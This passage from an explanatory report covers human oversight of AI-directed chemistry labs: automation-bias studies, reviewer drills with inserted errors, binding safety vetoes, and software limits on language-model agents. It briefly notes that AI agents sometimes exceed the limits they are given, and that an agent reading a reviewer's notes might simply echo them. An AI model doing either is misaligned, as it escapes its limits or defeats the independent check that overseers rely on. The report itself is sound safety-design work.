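The effect of following a wrong suggestion was probably larger than that, because the score seems to cover all six cases, including the three without errors, and because, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a test with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed the wrong one in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% for the least experienced readers and 30% for the most experienced. Heat maps of the areas the AI had relied on roughly halved the overall rate, a better result than in most of the explanation studies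 described earlier. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be. The researchers therefore treat the figures as evidence that the bias exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how common it is.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study, radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84% of cases when the AI estimates were correct and in 67% when they were deliberately wrong. Performance declined among early-stage residents but held steady among advanced ones.

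Reviewers can also miss problems that the software fails to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports on 10 readers who used a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the tool. The tool's false alarms did not cause similar harm, and readers cleared normal mammograms more often when the tool had wrongly marked them than when they had no marks.

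In the pathology study, experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. This can't be compared directly with the radiologists' 36%, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong answers and made them more accurate on average. Some of the 38 reversals may have been unrelated to the AI, since people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and the experts never repeated the task without the AI.

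The lowest accuracy comes from an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first 10 ratings were always correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. Every participant saw the 10 correct ratings first, so the experiment can't show how much those ratings contributed to the drop in accuracy.

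Other studies found less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Another three gave experts a task from their own job and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that didn't find bias also gave experts a task from their own job.

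One trial in real clinics is also mildly reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that they weren't copying its assessments. However, the trial included no planted errors for them to catch.

### What carries over to choosing experiments

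A chemist reviewing proposals is in a similar position to these clinicians. The advice is specific, plausible and often right, and checking it takes time that the chemist would like to spend on something else. The omission errors in mammography are especially relevant, because if the review screen highlights some proposals as risky, the chemist may look less closely at the rest.

Reviewing proposed experiments differs from reading mammograms mainly because nobody knows an experiment's result before running it, whereas a mammogram already has a correct reading when the radiologist looks at it. A proposal therefore counts as flawed here only if a competent reviewer could have faulted it beforehand, for example because it repeats a failed run or needs a flow rate that the pump can't deliver. Many weak proposals have no such flaw, so an expert has fewer clear errors to catch in laboratory review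 than in diagnosis.

The trials also used simulated settings, mostly with advice that was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. None measured whether people's vigilance declines over the weeks or months that a campaign lasts. Chemists do have some advantages over the trial participants. The project is usually their own, so the survey's finding about experts doing their real work is encouraging. Every experiment they approve also eventually produces a result, whereas the participants judged prepared cases.

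### What the approval rate hides

Suppose the chemist approves 94 of the 96 reactions on the plate. That is the right number if two of them are flawed and negligent if ten are. Even when two are flawed, the chemist may have rejected the wrong two:

| Flawed proposals | Flawed and rejected | Flawed and run | Sound but rejected | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
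| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |

The approval rate is 98% in every row. A lower rate wouldn't be better evidence of careful review, because a chemist could reach 80% by rejecting every fifth proposal unread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about human supervision of AI in general, warning that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. It recommends looking at rejection rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a review of individual cases.

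To fill in the table, the laboratory would need to know how many proposals were flawed, which it can't learn from the reviewer's decisions. One solution is to add some flawed proposals on purpose.

### Inserting known errors

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly putting mistakes into an AI's advice and recording whether the user notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They report no trial, but Cymek describes a similar practice at airports, where software inserts fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see.

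In a laboratory, the test could work as follows:

1. A colleague who doesn't review the campaign writes proposals that each have one checkable flaw. For the pyrrolidine reaction, one might use acetone as the solvent, which reacts with pyrrolidine. None should be dangerous, in case a later step fails.
2. Another expert, who knows that some proposals are flawed, looks for the flaws. Any that this person can't find are too hard for a fair test.
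3. The software mixes the flawed proposals into ordinary batches, in the usual format and at unpredictable times.
4. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software withdraws them before anyone weighs out a reagent, and fills the gap with a real proposal that the reviewer also has to see.
5. The software keeps these decisions out of the data that the algorithm learns from.
6. Someone tells the reviewer about each inserted error soon afterwards and discusses any that got through.

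The reviewer should know in advance that such tests happen, though not when. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can damage morale and that people may overreact by rejecting good advice. The laboratory should therefore also track how many ordinary proposals the reviewer rejects.

Suppose the reviewer catches 2 of 10 inserted errors. The best estimate of the detection rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Larger tests narrow it slowly:

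| Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 8 of 40 | 9% to 36% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

A laboratory can use the detection rate to estimate how many real flaws the chemist missed. If the two rejections on the 96-reaction plate were both justified and the chemist catches 20% of flaws, about ten reactions were flawed and eight of them ran. With the interval from the 10-error test, however, the number of flawed reactions could be between about 4 and 80, so the laboratory would learn almost nothing about how many it had run.

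A small test can still show whether the reviewer is paying some attention. Here the chemist rejected 20% of the inserted errors but only 2% of the ordinary proposals. If the four rejections had been random among all 106 proposals, two or more would have been of inserted errors only about 4% of the time. The chemist was probably reading the proposals, but not carefully enough to catch most of the inserted errors.

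The test is also likely to overstate how often the reviewer catches errors in everyday work. Ten inserted errors among 96 proposals make flaws much more common than usual, and people find common flaws more easily. A laboratory that keeps inserting errors can use this effect to improve everyday detection. Airports use fake threats partly for this reason, to help screeners find the extremely rare real ones. However, reviewing 100 inserted errors at five minutes each takes more than eight hours.

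### Recording the expert's view first

Another test is to ask the chemist for a choice before showing the recommendation. For a numerical setting, researchers who study advice measure how far a person moves towards it:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial choice, A is the advice and F is the final choice. If a chemist initially chooses to run a reaction at 55 °C, the algorithm recommends 70 °C and the chemist settles on 67 °C, then w is 12/15, or 0.8. When w is 0, the advice had no effect, and when w is 1, the chemist adopted it completely.

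A high value doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because deferring to a better adviser is sensible. A lab can test for it by comparing how far a chemist moves towards sound proposals and towards deliberately inserted errors. A chemist who moves just as far towards both isn't examining either. Rosbach and colleagues used a similar measure, which always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51 among pathologists. Poor AI estimates influenced the pathologists less than good ones did, but still influenced them.

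When an experiment has 11 parameters, the chemist's own recipe will nearly always differ from the recommendation, so the difference means little. The software could instead show the recommended conditions, hide the predicted result, and ask the chemist to forecast the result. A chemist who can't make a forecast has no independent view of the proposal, which is useful to know before the laboratory relies on that person's approval. The laboratory can also compare the forecasts with the results weeks later.

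The software has to finalize its recommendation before it receives the expert's choice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a language model gave clinicians an opinion that was meant to be independent. In a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Unlike ordinary Bayesian optimization, a language-model agent might read the chemist's notes, and its agreement would then be worthless as a check.

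### Logging time and reasons

Review times are easy to record but reveal only extreme cases. A chemist who approves an 11-parameter recipe in four seconds has not reviewed it, but a long time is weak evidence of careful review, since the chemist may have left the screen open and walked away. Even eye tracking can miss a serious problem. In the mammography study with the commercial tool, sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, but readers' fixations on the missed cancers shortened only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

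Written reasons are more informative when they cite something specific, such as "the run at 65 °C with the same ligand gave 74%", than when they could apply to any proposal, such as "looks fine". A colleague could check this by trying to match ten approval notes to their ten proposals after shuffling them. If the colleague can't, the notes are probably a formality. But even a good note doesn't guarantee that the stated reason drove the decision, as Kutchukian and colleagues found with medicinal chemists.

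### What helps, and what it costs

When there are too many proposals, reviewing fewer of them more carefully may not help. Suppose ten of the 96 reactions on the plate are flawed, and a flaw takes 5 minutes to find on average. By Lijo's formula, the chemist with an hour would find about 1.2 flaws by spending 38 seconds on every reaction. With five minutes on each of 12 random reactions, the chemist would find about 0.8, because most of the flawed ones aren't among the 12.

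The formula overstates how well the hurried review works because it assumes that the chemist starts finding flaws immediately. If reading the conditions takes 30 seconds, the hurried review finds about 0.25 flaws and the selective one about 0.7. Choosing the 12 reactions well matters more than either assumption. If half of the flawed reactions are among them, the chemist finds about three. Good candidates for review are expensive experiments, conditions far from anything tried before, and proposals where the chemist's forecast disagrees with the model's. The chemist should also review a few chosen at random, because reviewers tend to assume that whatever the software doesn't flag is safe.

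Disagreement between the reviewer and the AI is a particularly good trigger for a prompt about responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose 10 cases, after which they saw GPT-5.2's opinion and could revise their answers. One group was prompted about their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and their final accuracy was 72%, against 59% for a control group. Telling another group beforehand that they bore full responsibility made no difference (60%). A group told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 50%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The size of the benefit from prompting is uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians and the cases were adapted from exam questions. Still, the study suggests that a laboratory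 will gain little from a form on which the reviewer accepts responsibility for every approval.

Having reviewers make their own choice before they see the AI's recommendation has mixed support as a remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in the test with altered mammogram ratings, radiologists who decided first still changed a correct reading to match a wrong rating in 34% of cases, while those who saw the wrong rating first followed it in 36%. The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither is precise because the test had only six readers.

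Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 85% when they saw it first. The last two scores did not differ significantly overall, but clinicians who saw the advice first did 9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer if they followed the instructions. Because the advice was mostly good, the trial shows the drawbacks of deciding first more clearly than the protection it gives against bad advice.

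Reviewers can keep much of the benefit of good advice even if they make their own choice before seeing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, 10 radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with an AI. They changed only 9.7% of their readings, but the share of suspicious cases they identified rose from 72% to 82%. A laboratory could reasonably ask reviewers for an unaided choice on perhaps one proposal in ten, mainly to measure whether their approval has become automatic.

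A second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. Two independent reviewers who each catch 20% of flaws should together catch 36%, and two who each catch 70% should catch 91%. Cymek used simulated mammograms to test whether people make less effort when they share the work. In each experiment, about 20 participants searched alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. Those who couldn't see the marks showed no sign of reduced effort. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than people working alone, although the pairs in which the second inspector couldn't see the marks also raised more false alarms.

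The second chemist should therefore not see the first one's decision. This independent review doubles review time and will probably lead to more rejections of sound proposals. Two chemists from the same group may also share blind spots, like the students who all worked at pH 8, and would then catch less than calculated.

Rotating reviewers could plausibly help, because a newcomer hasn't been through the long run of good recommendations, but none of the trials described here tested it. A newcomer also doesn't know the campaign's history. Chemists disagree with one another more than with their own earlier judgments, so a method such as COBOL would be learning from several people's opinions as if they were one person's. Rotating every few weeks, with some overlap, would limit both problems.

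If reviewers still miss most of the inserted errors after such changes, the laboratory should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. For routine experiments, it could let the algorithm run anything within fixed ranges and use the expert's time to set those ranges.

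## Approving hazardous experiments and AI agents that run equipment

A lab can reasonably let an algorithm run any experiment within fixed ranges when the worst likely outcome is a poor yield. Human approval meant to improve results can be advice that the algorithm weighs against its own predictions. But if an experiment could injure someone or wreck a reactor, a person must be able to stop it with a binding veto, which is a rejection that the system cannot bypass.

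### Why one button can't do both jobs

Suppose a seal on the flow reactor has started to leak, and a run at 70 °C could spray hot pyrrolidine, which is corrosive and flammable, so the chemist rejects candidate B. If the software has only one reject button, it can't distinguish this safety rejection from an objection to B's yield.

If the software treats the rejection as advice, as COBOL does to keep its no-harm guarantee, B may still run if its prediction is good enough to outweigh the objection. In the earlier COBOL example, the chemist's dislike took 6 points off B's score. If B's upper confidence bound had been 100 instead of 94, B would still have beaten C by 94 to 93, however dangerous it was.

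If every rejection is binding, a chemist who merely expects a poor yield can rule out hot reactions for the rest of the campaign, including the one with the best yield.

A preference model would also wrongly interpret the rejection as the chemist's judgment that hot reactions are unpromising, and would keep avoiding them after someone had replaced the seal.

Approvals are just as ambiguous when one button covers both yield and safety. A chemist who approves an experiment as a gamble on yield also certifies that it is safe, perhaps without having considered the question. Yet a vague doubt about safety is a good reason to stop and check, even though such a doubt about yield is a weak reason to override.

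A laboratory can avoid these problems by asking two questions and handling the answers differently:

| | Is it worth running? | Is it safe to run? |
|---|---|---|
| After a "no" | The algorithm weighs the objection | Nothing runs |
| If nobody answers | The algorithm may go ahead | Nothing runs |
| Use of the answer | Teaches the algorithm what the expert expects | Becomes a limit, with no effect on predicted yield |
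| What can reverse a "no" | New results | A named person, once the cause is fixed |

The veto should cover a range of conditions, since a candidate close to B would be just as dangerous with a leaking seal. The software that sends commands to the equipment should enforce the veto, so that a fault in the optimizer can't undo it.

A veto stops only the hazards that a reviewer notices, and the chemist in the earlier example caught just 20% of the inserted errors. Fixed limits should therefore block known hazards, and the reviewer should look for hazards that the limits don't cover.

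### Reviewing a protocol that an agent wrote

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, the algorithm proposes a few numbers for a procedure that people have already worked out. A language-model agent may write the whole procedure, send it to the instruments and interpret the data. King notes that a false statement from such an agent is merely undesirable, whereas a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

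The expert then has much more to review than the choice of experiment:

- **Quantities.** If the agent takes a stock solution to be ten times weaker than it is, a planned 10 equivalents of pyrrolidine becomes 100.
- **Reagents.** The bottle in each position has to contain what the protocol assumes, and nothing in it should react dangerously with the solvent, the tubing or the waste.
- **Sequence.** The order and speed of each addition can matter as much as the amount.
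- **Equipment limits.** The vessel, pump and cooling system have to cope with the planned volume, pressure and heat.
- **Interpretation.** A wrong reading of one result can become the starting point for the next step.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes a case in which the hazard depends on how quickly a catalyst is added. An AI planner proposes adding all of the catalyst at once, and a simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300 °C. The software rejects the plan, and the planner revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A reviewer who saw only the reagents, amounts and target temperature could have approved the first version. The paper presents this as a documented case but doesn't name the reaction, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence that the framework works.

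It also describes a failure of interpretation. An AI-directed synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the target, so mass spectrometry did not at first distinguish them. The system continued to the next steps and ended with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance. Errors can also accumulate without laboratory equipment. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that built later steps on a small early error.

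Le Cong, a Stanford scientist interviewed by the biotechnology magazine GEN, recommends instructing the agent to get human approval for any action not explicitly stated in the protocol. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the agent follows it, and according to the same article, AI systems sometimes exceed the limits they are given. Separate software therefore has to check the commands the agent sends to the equipment.

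### An agent with limits that people approve

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Toronto group's test of such checks on a real instrument. The group gave a language-model agent control over measurements in a search for the best way to make an orange azo dye from p-toluidine. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared the 28 reactions by hand. The agent then chose which to analyse by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

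Before the campaign, the researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the analytical method, the volume per injection, the number of injections and the wells the agent could sample. Once a separate switch was also turned on, the agent could submit measurements, interpret them, repeat failed ones and end the campaign without asking each time. It could not approve its own campaign, use an unregistered sample or bypass another user's claim on the instrument. The laboratory server checked each request, and the instrument's computer checked it again.

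The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and identified potassium permanganate, at the highest amount tested, as the best oxidant. A separate analysis of the data gave the same result, and three chemists confirmed the agent's identification of the product. The agent correctly flagged the other two wells as failed sample transfers, but the campaign ended without data from them.

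The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, all in the first 52 minutes:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 |

In the last case, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review. This was the only refusal that concerned permission, and the other 11 prevented duplication or conflicts over the instrument. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its budget. This is reassuring about its behaviour, but it means the campaign barely tested the most important limits.

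The researcher, not the agent, bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, but the limit excluded another 11 that the agent had submitted before the campaign was approved. A laboratory that copies this design needs a quick, recorded way to change limits, and any limit on a hazardous material should include all of the material used, inside or outside the campaign.

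Nobody tested the emergency stop, which blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish. That is acceptable for a small sample in an analyser but would not be for an overheating reactor. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The software can refuse an injection because the queue is full, but it can't check whether a proposed reaction might explode. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent that assesses hazards before people approve the limits.

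### An agent that judges its own designs

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026), a workshop proposal from July 2026, gives the agent more authority. Hur and Lee observe that in most self-driving laboratories a person still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative, and they argue that in an agentic laboratory the agent must decide this itself. Their agent would use the literature to suggest promising conditions, rank them using past results and remove infeasible designs before anything runs. One planned use is growing antibody-producing cells in small bioreactors, where the agent would adjust feeding, acidity, temperature and oxygen. A second component would decide when a cheap measurement was good enough to replace an expensive one.

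The proposal has no results yet. Hur and Lee plan to compare the agent with human-guided design, random search, grid search and ordinary Bayesian optimization, measuring the number of experiments needed to reach a target and the share of proposed experiments that are infeasible. They also plan to pass results through a statistical model and a separate feasibility check, because Gupta, Hartford and Liu found that some language-model agents chose the same experiments even when the results they received were shuffled.

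Even if this works, a low rate of infeasible proposals would not show that the experiments are safe, because a reactor may be able to carry out a dangerous reaction. An agent that reviews its own plan may also repeat the mistake it made when writing it. The Toronto design is safer in this respect because people set the limits and separate software enforces them. But Toronto's agent only chose among finished reactions, so the comparison doesn't show that the same design could safely control a synthesis.

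### Approving limits or approving every experiment

The main argument for approving limits once per campaign is that reviewing every experiment would take too much staff time. The Toronto group's simulator allowed 15 minutes per injection, so one instrument running 24 hours a day could handle 96. A hypothetical laboratory with four such instruments could run 384 a day. If each required 13 minutes of human thought, as in the catalysis campaign mentioned earlier, reviewing them would take 83 hours a day and require more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

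One person reviewing 384 experiments in an eight-hour day would have 75 seconds for each. By Lijo's formula, that reviewer would find about 22% of the flaws if a flaw takes 5 minutes to find on average. If every experiment needs approval and each choice depends on the last result, the instruments also stand idle for the 16 hours when the reviewer is away, and the laboratory runs 128 experiments a day instead of 384.

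Over five days, the laboratory would run 1,920 experiments. Reviewing every experiment at 13 minutes each would take 416 hours. Two people could instead spend a full day each on the campaign's limits, or 16 hours in all. If the software also sent 2% of experiments to a person because they were close to a limit or unlike anything tried before, that would add about eight reviews a day, taking about 100 minutes.

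*Safe-SDL* argues that as laboratories become faster and more capable, operators understand less of what the AI is doing, which could reduce their oversight to "a rubber-stamp function". The paper reports no test of reviewers working at different speeds. The arithmetic and the evidence on inattentive review from other professions both support the argument, but neither establishes the speed at which laboratory review stops working.

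The case for approving each experiment is that people who set limits in advance can't foresee everything an agent will try. A reviewer who sees the actual plan may notice that the room's ventilation is out of order or that a new reagent has an unfamiliar hazard. The argument is strong when experiments are slow, dangerous or of a new kind. Reviewing ten experiments a week at 13 minutes each takes only about two hours.

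A laboratory could start by approving each experiment individually and relax this requirement as experience accumulates. *Safe-SDL* recommends increasing autonomy only after a safe record, typically hundreds of operations, and reducing it automatically after an incident. Hundreds may be too few for serious hazards, since 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 1%. A laboratory running 384 experiments a day would complete 300 operations in less than a day, and a 1% rate would mean almost four incidents daily.

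### When permitted steps are dangerous together

The most serious objection to campaign-level approval is that steps can be dangerous in combination even when each is within its limit. An agent might be allowed to use bleach in one reaction and acid in another, and to empty both into the same waste bottle, where they would release chlorine gas. Or it might be allowed to add up to 5 mL of a reagent at a time, and make ten additions before the first had reacted.

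People can't check every combination beforehand. Twenty reagents make 190 pairs, which a chemist could review in a table, but ten kinds of operation make a million possible six-step sequences. Reviewing each experiment separately doesn't solve the problem, because the bleach and the acid may belong to experiments that two people approved on different days.

One response is to set limits on the state of the laboratory as well as on each step. The software would track the total amount of unreacted reagent and the contents of each waste bottle. *Safe-SDL* proposes that the software reserve the equipment, simulate the whole plan and check the path to the final state for violations before sending any commands, then confirm afterwards that the real outcome matched the plan.

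A second reply is to correct commands while the experiment runs. For a reactor that must stay below 80 °C, one of the framework's rules, known as a control barrier function, would limit how fast the temperature T may rise:

dT/dt ≤ γ (80 − T)

With γ at 0.1 per minute, a reactor at 70 °C may warm by at most 1 °C per minute, and one at 78 °C by at most 0.2 °C per minute. If the agent commands faster heating, the controller changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy the rule. The guarantee depends on an accurate model and enough control over the temperature. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no command will satisfy the rule.

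Both replies require someone to have included the relevant hazard in the model. A simulator that doesn't include the reaction between bleach and acid will approve the shared waste bottle. *Safe-SDL* accepts that new reactions may need conservative assumptions until experiments have characterized them. There is also little evidence that the framework prevents accidents. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), an October proposal that uses Safe-SDL to check commands before they reach the instruments, leaves systematic hardware testing for later.

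The most dependable safeguard is to run reactions at a small scale, which limits the harm a mistake can do. The 28 Toronto reactions had a volume of 0.2 mL each, or less than 6 mL in total. A mistake at that scale can still release something toxic, but much less material can burn or boil over. A laboratory can let an agent explore freely at small scale and require individual approval before anyone repeats a reaction in a larger vessel.

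Checks on execution also don't establish whether an experiment should be done at all. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA simulates the instrument code before running it. The simulation may catch an attempt to measure a sample that hasn't been loaded, but not a request to make something harmful. The biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, said the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and the ability to pause experiments. Someone therefore has to review the purpose of the work before approving limits on how the agent does it.

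### Incident reports and guidance

Accident rates would help a laboratory decide how strict to be, but the available reports are too vague to provide them. *Safe-SDL* lists overheating under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, misidentified materials and lapses in biological containment, without saying how often, where or when they occurred. It calls for international reporting of incidents and near misses, as in aviation.

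Guidance is also at an early stage. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, called for safeguards as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (August 2026) announced a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments. At the time, the company was still working with its first partners on safety evaluations and best practices. Complying with the specification can't yet replace a laboratory's own hazard review.

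### Fixing faults from a distance

A laboratory that runs overnight also needs someone to deal with faults. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock with remote help from graduate students. Restarting software from home is fairly simple, but picking up a dropped vial means steering a robot arm while watching through a camera.

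In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested remote control of a robot arm with six people who had little experience of it. Over 86 trials, participants used the arm to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing vial holder or retrieve a fallen vial. One control mode put all six directions of movement on a single knob, and the other assigned two of the rotations to separate keys. With the separate keys, participants finished about 26 seconds faster on average, and success on the interrupted transfer rose from 71% to 86%, a difference of only two successes with 14 trials per mode.

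The failures matter more for safety. They included collisions, overextending the arm and triggering its force limit, any of which could cause a spill in a stopped experiment. Practice helped. In a second test, eight participants had to steer around obstacles. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, but all eight participants succeeded on the sixth. On-call staff should therefore practise with empty vials before they handle a real fault.

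Remote help is also too slow for some hazards. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Even when a reaction is slower, the person on call may be asleep, so the equipment has to reach a safe state without waiting for an answer. For the leaking flow reactor, that could mean stopping the pumps and heater automatically and keeping them off until someone has inspected the seal.

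## Testing whether expert review improved the campaign

When a chemist rejects a proposed experiment, the laboratory doesn't run it, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was right. Suppose the chemist rejects candidate B and runs C instead, which yields 79%. The override was a mistake if B would have yielded 90% with little impurity, even though 79% looks respectable.

The effect of one override is

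d = result of the replacement − result of the rejected experiment

and the laboratory knows only the first of these numbers. The model's prediction is a poor substitute for the second. It was 70% for B, so the override seems to have gained 9 points, but that 70 was mostly the model's baseline.

The algorithm would have run an approved experiment anyway, so any direct effect of review on the results has to come from the overrides. If a chemist overrides 20 of 100 proposals and each override raises the yield by 4 points on average, review raises the average yield across all 100 experiments by 0.8 points. At 13 minutes per proposal, reviewing all 100 takes almost 22 hours.

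Laboratories can recover the missing results in several ways, at very different costs:

| Method | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a random share of the rejected experiments | One extra experiment per override checked | Whether overrides improved the next result | How overrides changed later proposals |
| Run campaigns with and without review | At least twice the experiments, usually far more | The effect on the whole campaign | Small effects, unless there are many campaigns |
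| Replay choices on a fully measured dataset | Measuring every combination once | The result of every rejected experiment | Information that an expert gets only at the bench |

### Running some of the rejected experiments

Suppose a chemist overrides 20 proposals in a campaign. The laboratory always runs the replacement. In 8 of the 20 cases, it also runs the rejected candidate beside it, on the same day and with the same stock solutions. (The yields below are invented.)

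| Override | Replacement | Rejected candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 66% | +12 |
| 5 | 81% | 83% | −2 |
| 6 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| 9 | 79% | 72% | +7 |
| 12 | 83% | 91% | −8 |
| 13 | 77% | 70% | +7 |
| 17 | 80% | 76% | +4 |
| 20 | 76% | 77% | −1 |

The replacements did better in five of the eight pairs and averaged 4 points higher across all eight. The differences have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points, so the 95% interval for the average is −2 to 10. The chemist's overrides probably helped, but the data are also consistent with a small loss. If the laboratory only wants to assess these 20 overrides, and not predict how the chemist will do in future, the interval narrows to about −1 to 9, because it has already checked 40% of them.

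Average yield may also be the wrong measure. The highest yield in the table, 91%, came from a candidate that the chemist rejected. If the best result before these experiments was 85%, that candidate improved on it by 6 points, while none of the eight replacements improved on it. This chemist avoids poor experiments at the risk of missing excellent ones, which is a bad approach when the campaign's purpose is to find the best conditions. If the 12 unchecked rejections are similar to the checked ones, one or two of them would also have beaten every replacement in the table.

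The laboratory should measure the property that prompted the override. If the chemist rejected B because of impurity, a yield of 90% wouldn't show that the override was wrong unless B also stayed under the 3% impurity limit. Running B also tests the impurity forecast in the override record.

A few rules keep the comparison fair:

- The software picks which rejected candidates to run, and does so only after the chemist has recorded the override and the replacement. A chemist who picked them might choose the rejections that seemed safest to defend.
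- Safety rejections never enter the draw, so the check says nothing about whether they were justified.
- Whoever measures the products doesn't know which came from the chemist's choice.
- Both results go into the algorithm's data, so the extra experiment also helps the campaign.

Eight pairs are too few for a firm answer. With differences this variable, a laboratory would need nearly 30 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 4 points. Few campaigns have that many overrides, so a laboratory would have to combine pairs from several campaigns, and probably from several chemists. Individual results are useful much sooner. A single rejected candidate that yields 91% is enough reason to test similar candidates, regardless of the average difference.

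Paired runs measure only the immediate effect of an override. A replacement also changes what the algorithm learns and therefore what it proposes next. The laboratory can estimate part of this later effect by fitting the surrogate model twice, once without the eight rejected results and once without the eight replacements, and checking which version better predicts later experiments. It would have to run separate campaigns to measure the whole effect.

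### Running whole campaigns in parallel

In a parallel test, one campaign includes expert review and another runs the algorithm's proposals unchanged. Both need the same starting data, equipment and number of experiments, and the expert must not see results from the unreviewed campaign.

Repeated campaigns differ by chance, which makes the effect of expert review hard to detect. If the final yield varies by 5 points (one standard deviation) between otherwise identical campaigns, detecting a 4-point benefit with 80% probability takes about 25 campaigns with review and 25 without. At 50 experiments per campaign, that is 2,500 experiments. Hardly any laboratory could justify this many, and the published comparisons on real chemistry are much smaller.

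*Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) compared how well chemists and an algorithm mapped the conditions under which a newly discovered compound crystallizes. The compound is a wheel-shaped cluster containing 120 molybdenum and 6 cerium atoms. Two PhD students each ran one campaign, and the algorithm and a random method ran two each. Every campaign began with the same 89 results and added 10 rounds of 10 experiments. A robot mixed the solutions for every experiment, heated them to 90 °C for half an hour and left samples to stand overnight.

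The researchers then trained a separate model on the data from each method and measured how accurately it predicted crystallization:

| Method | Prediction accuracy | Crystals found in each run |
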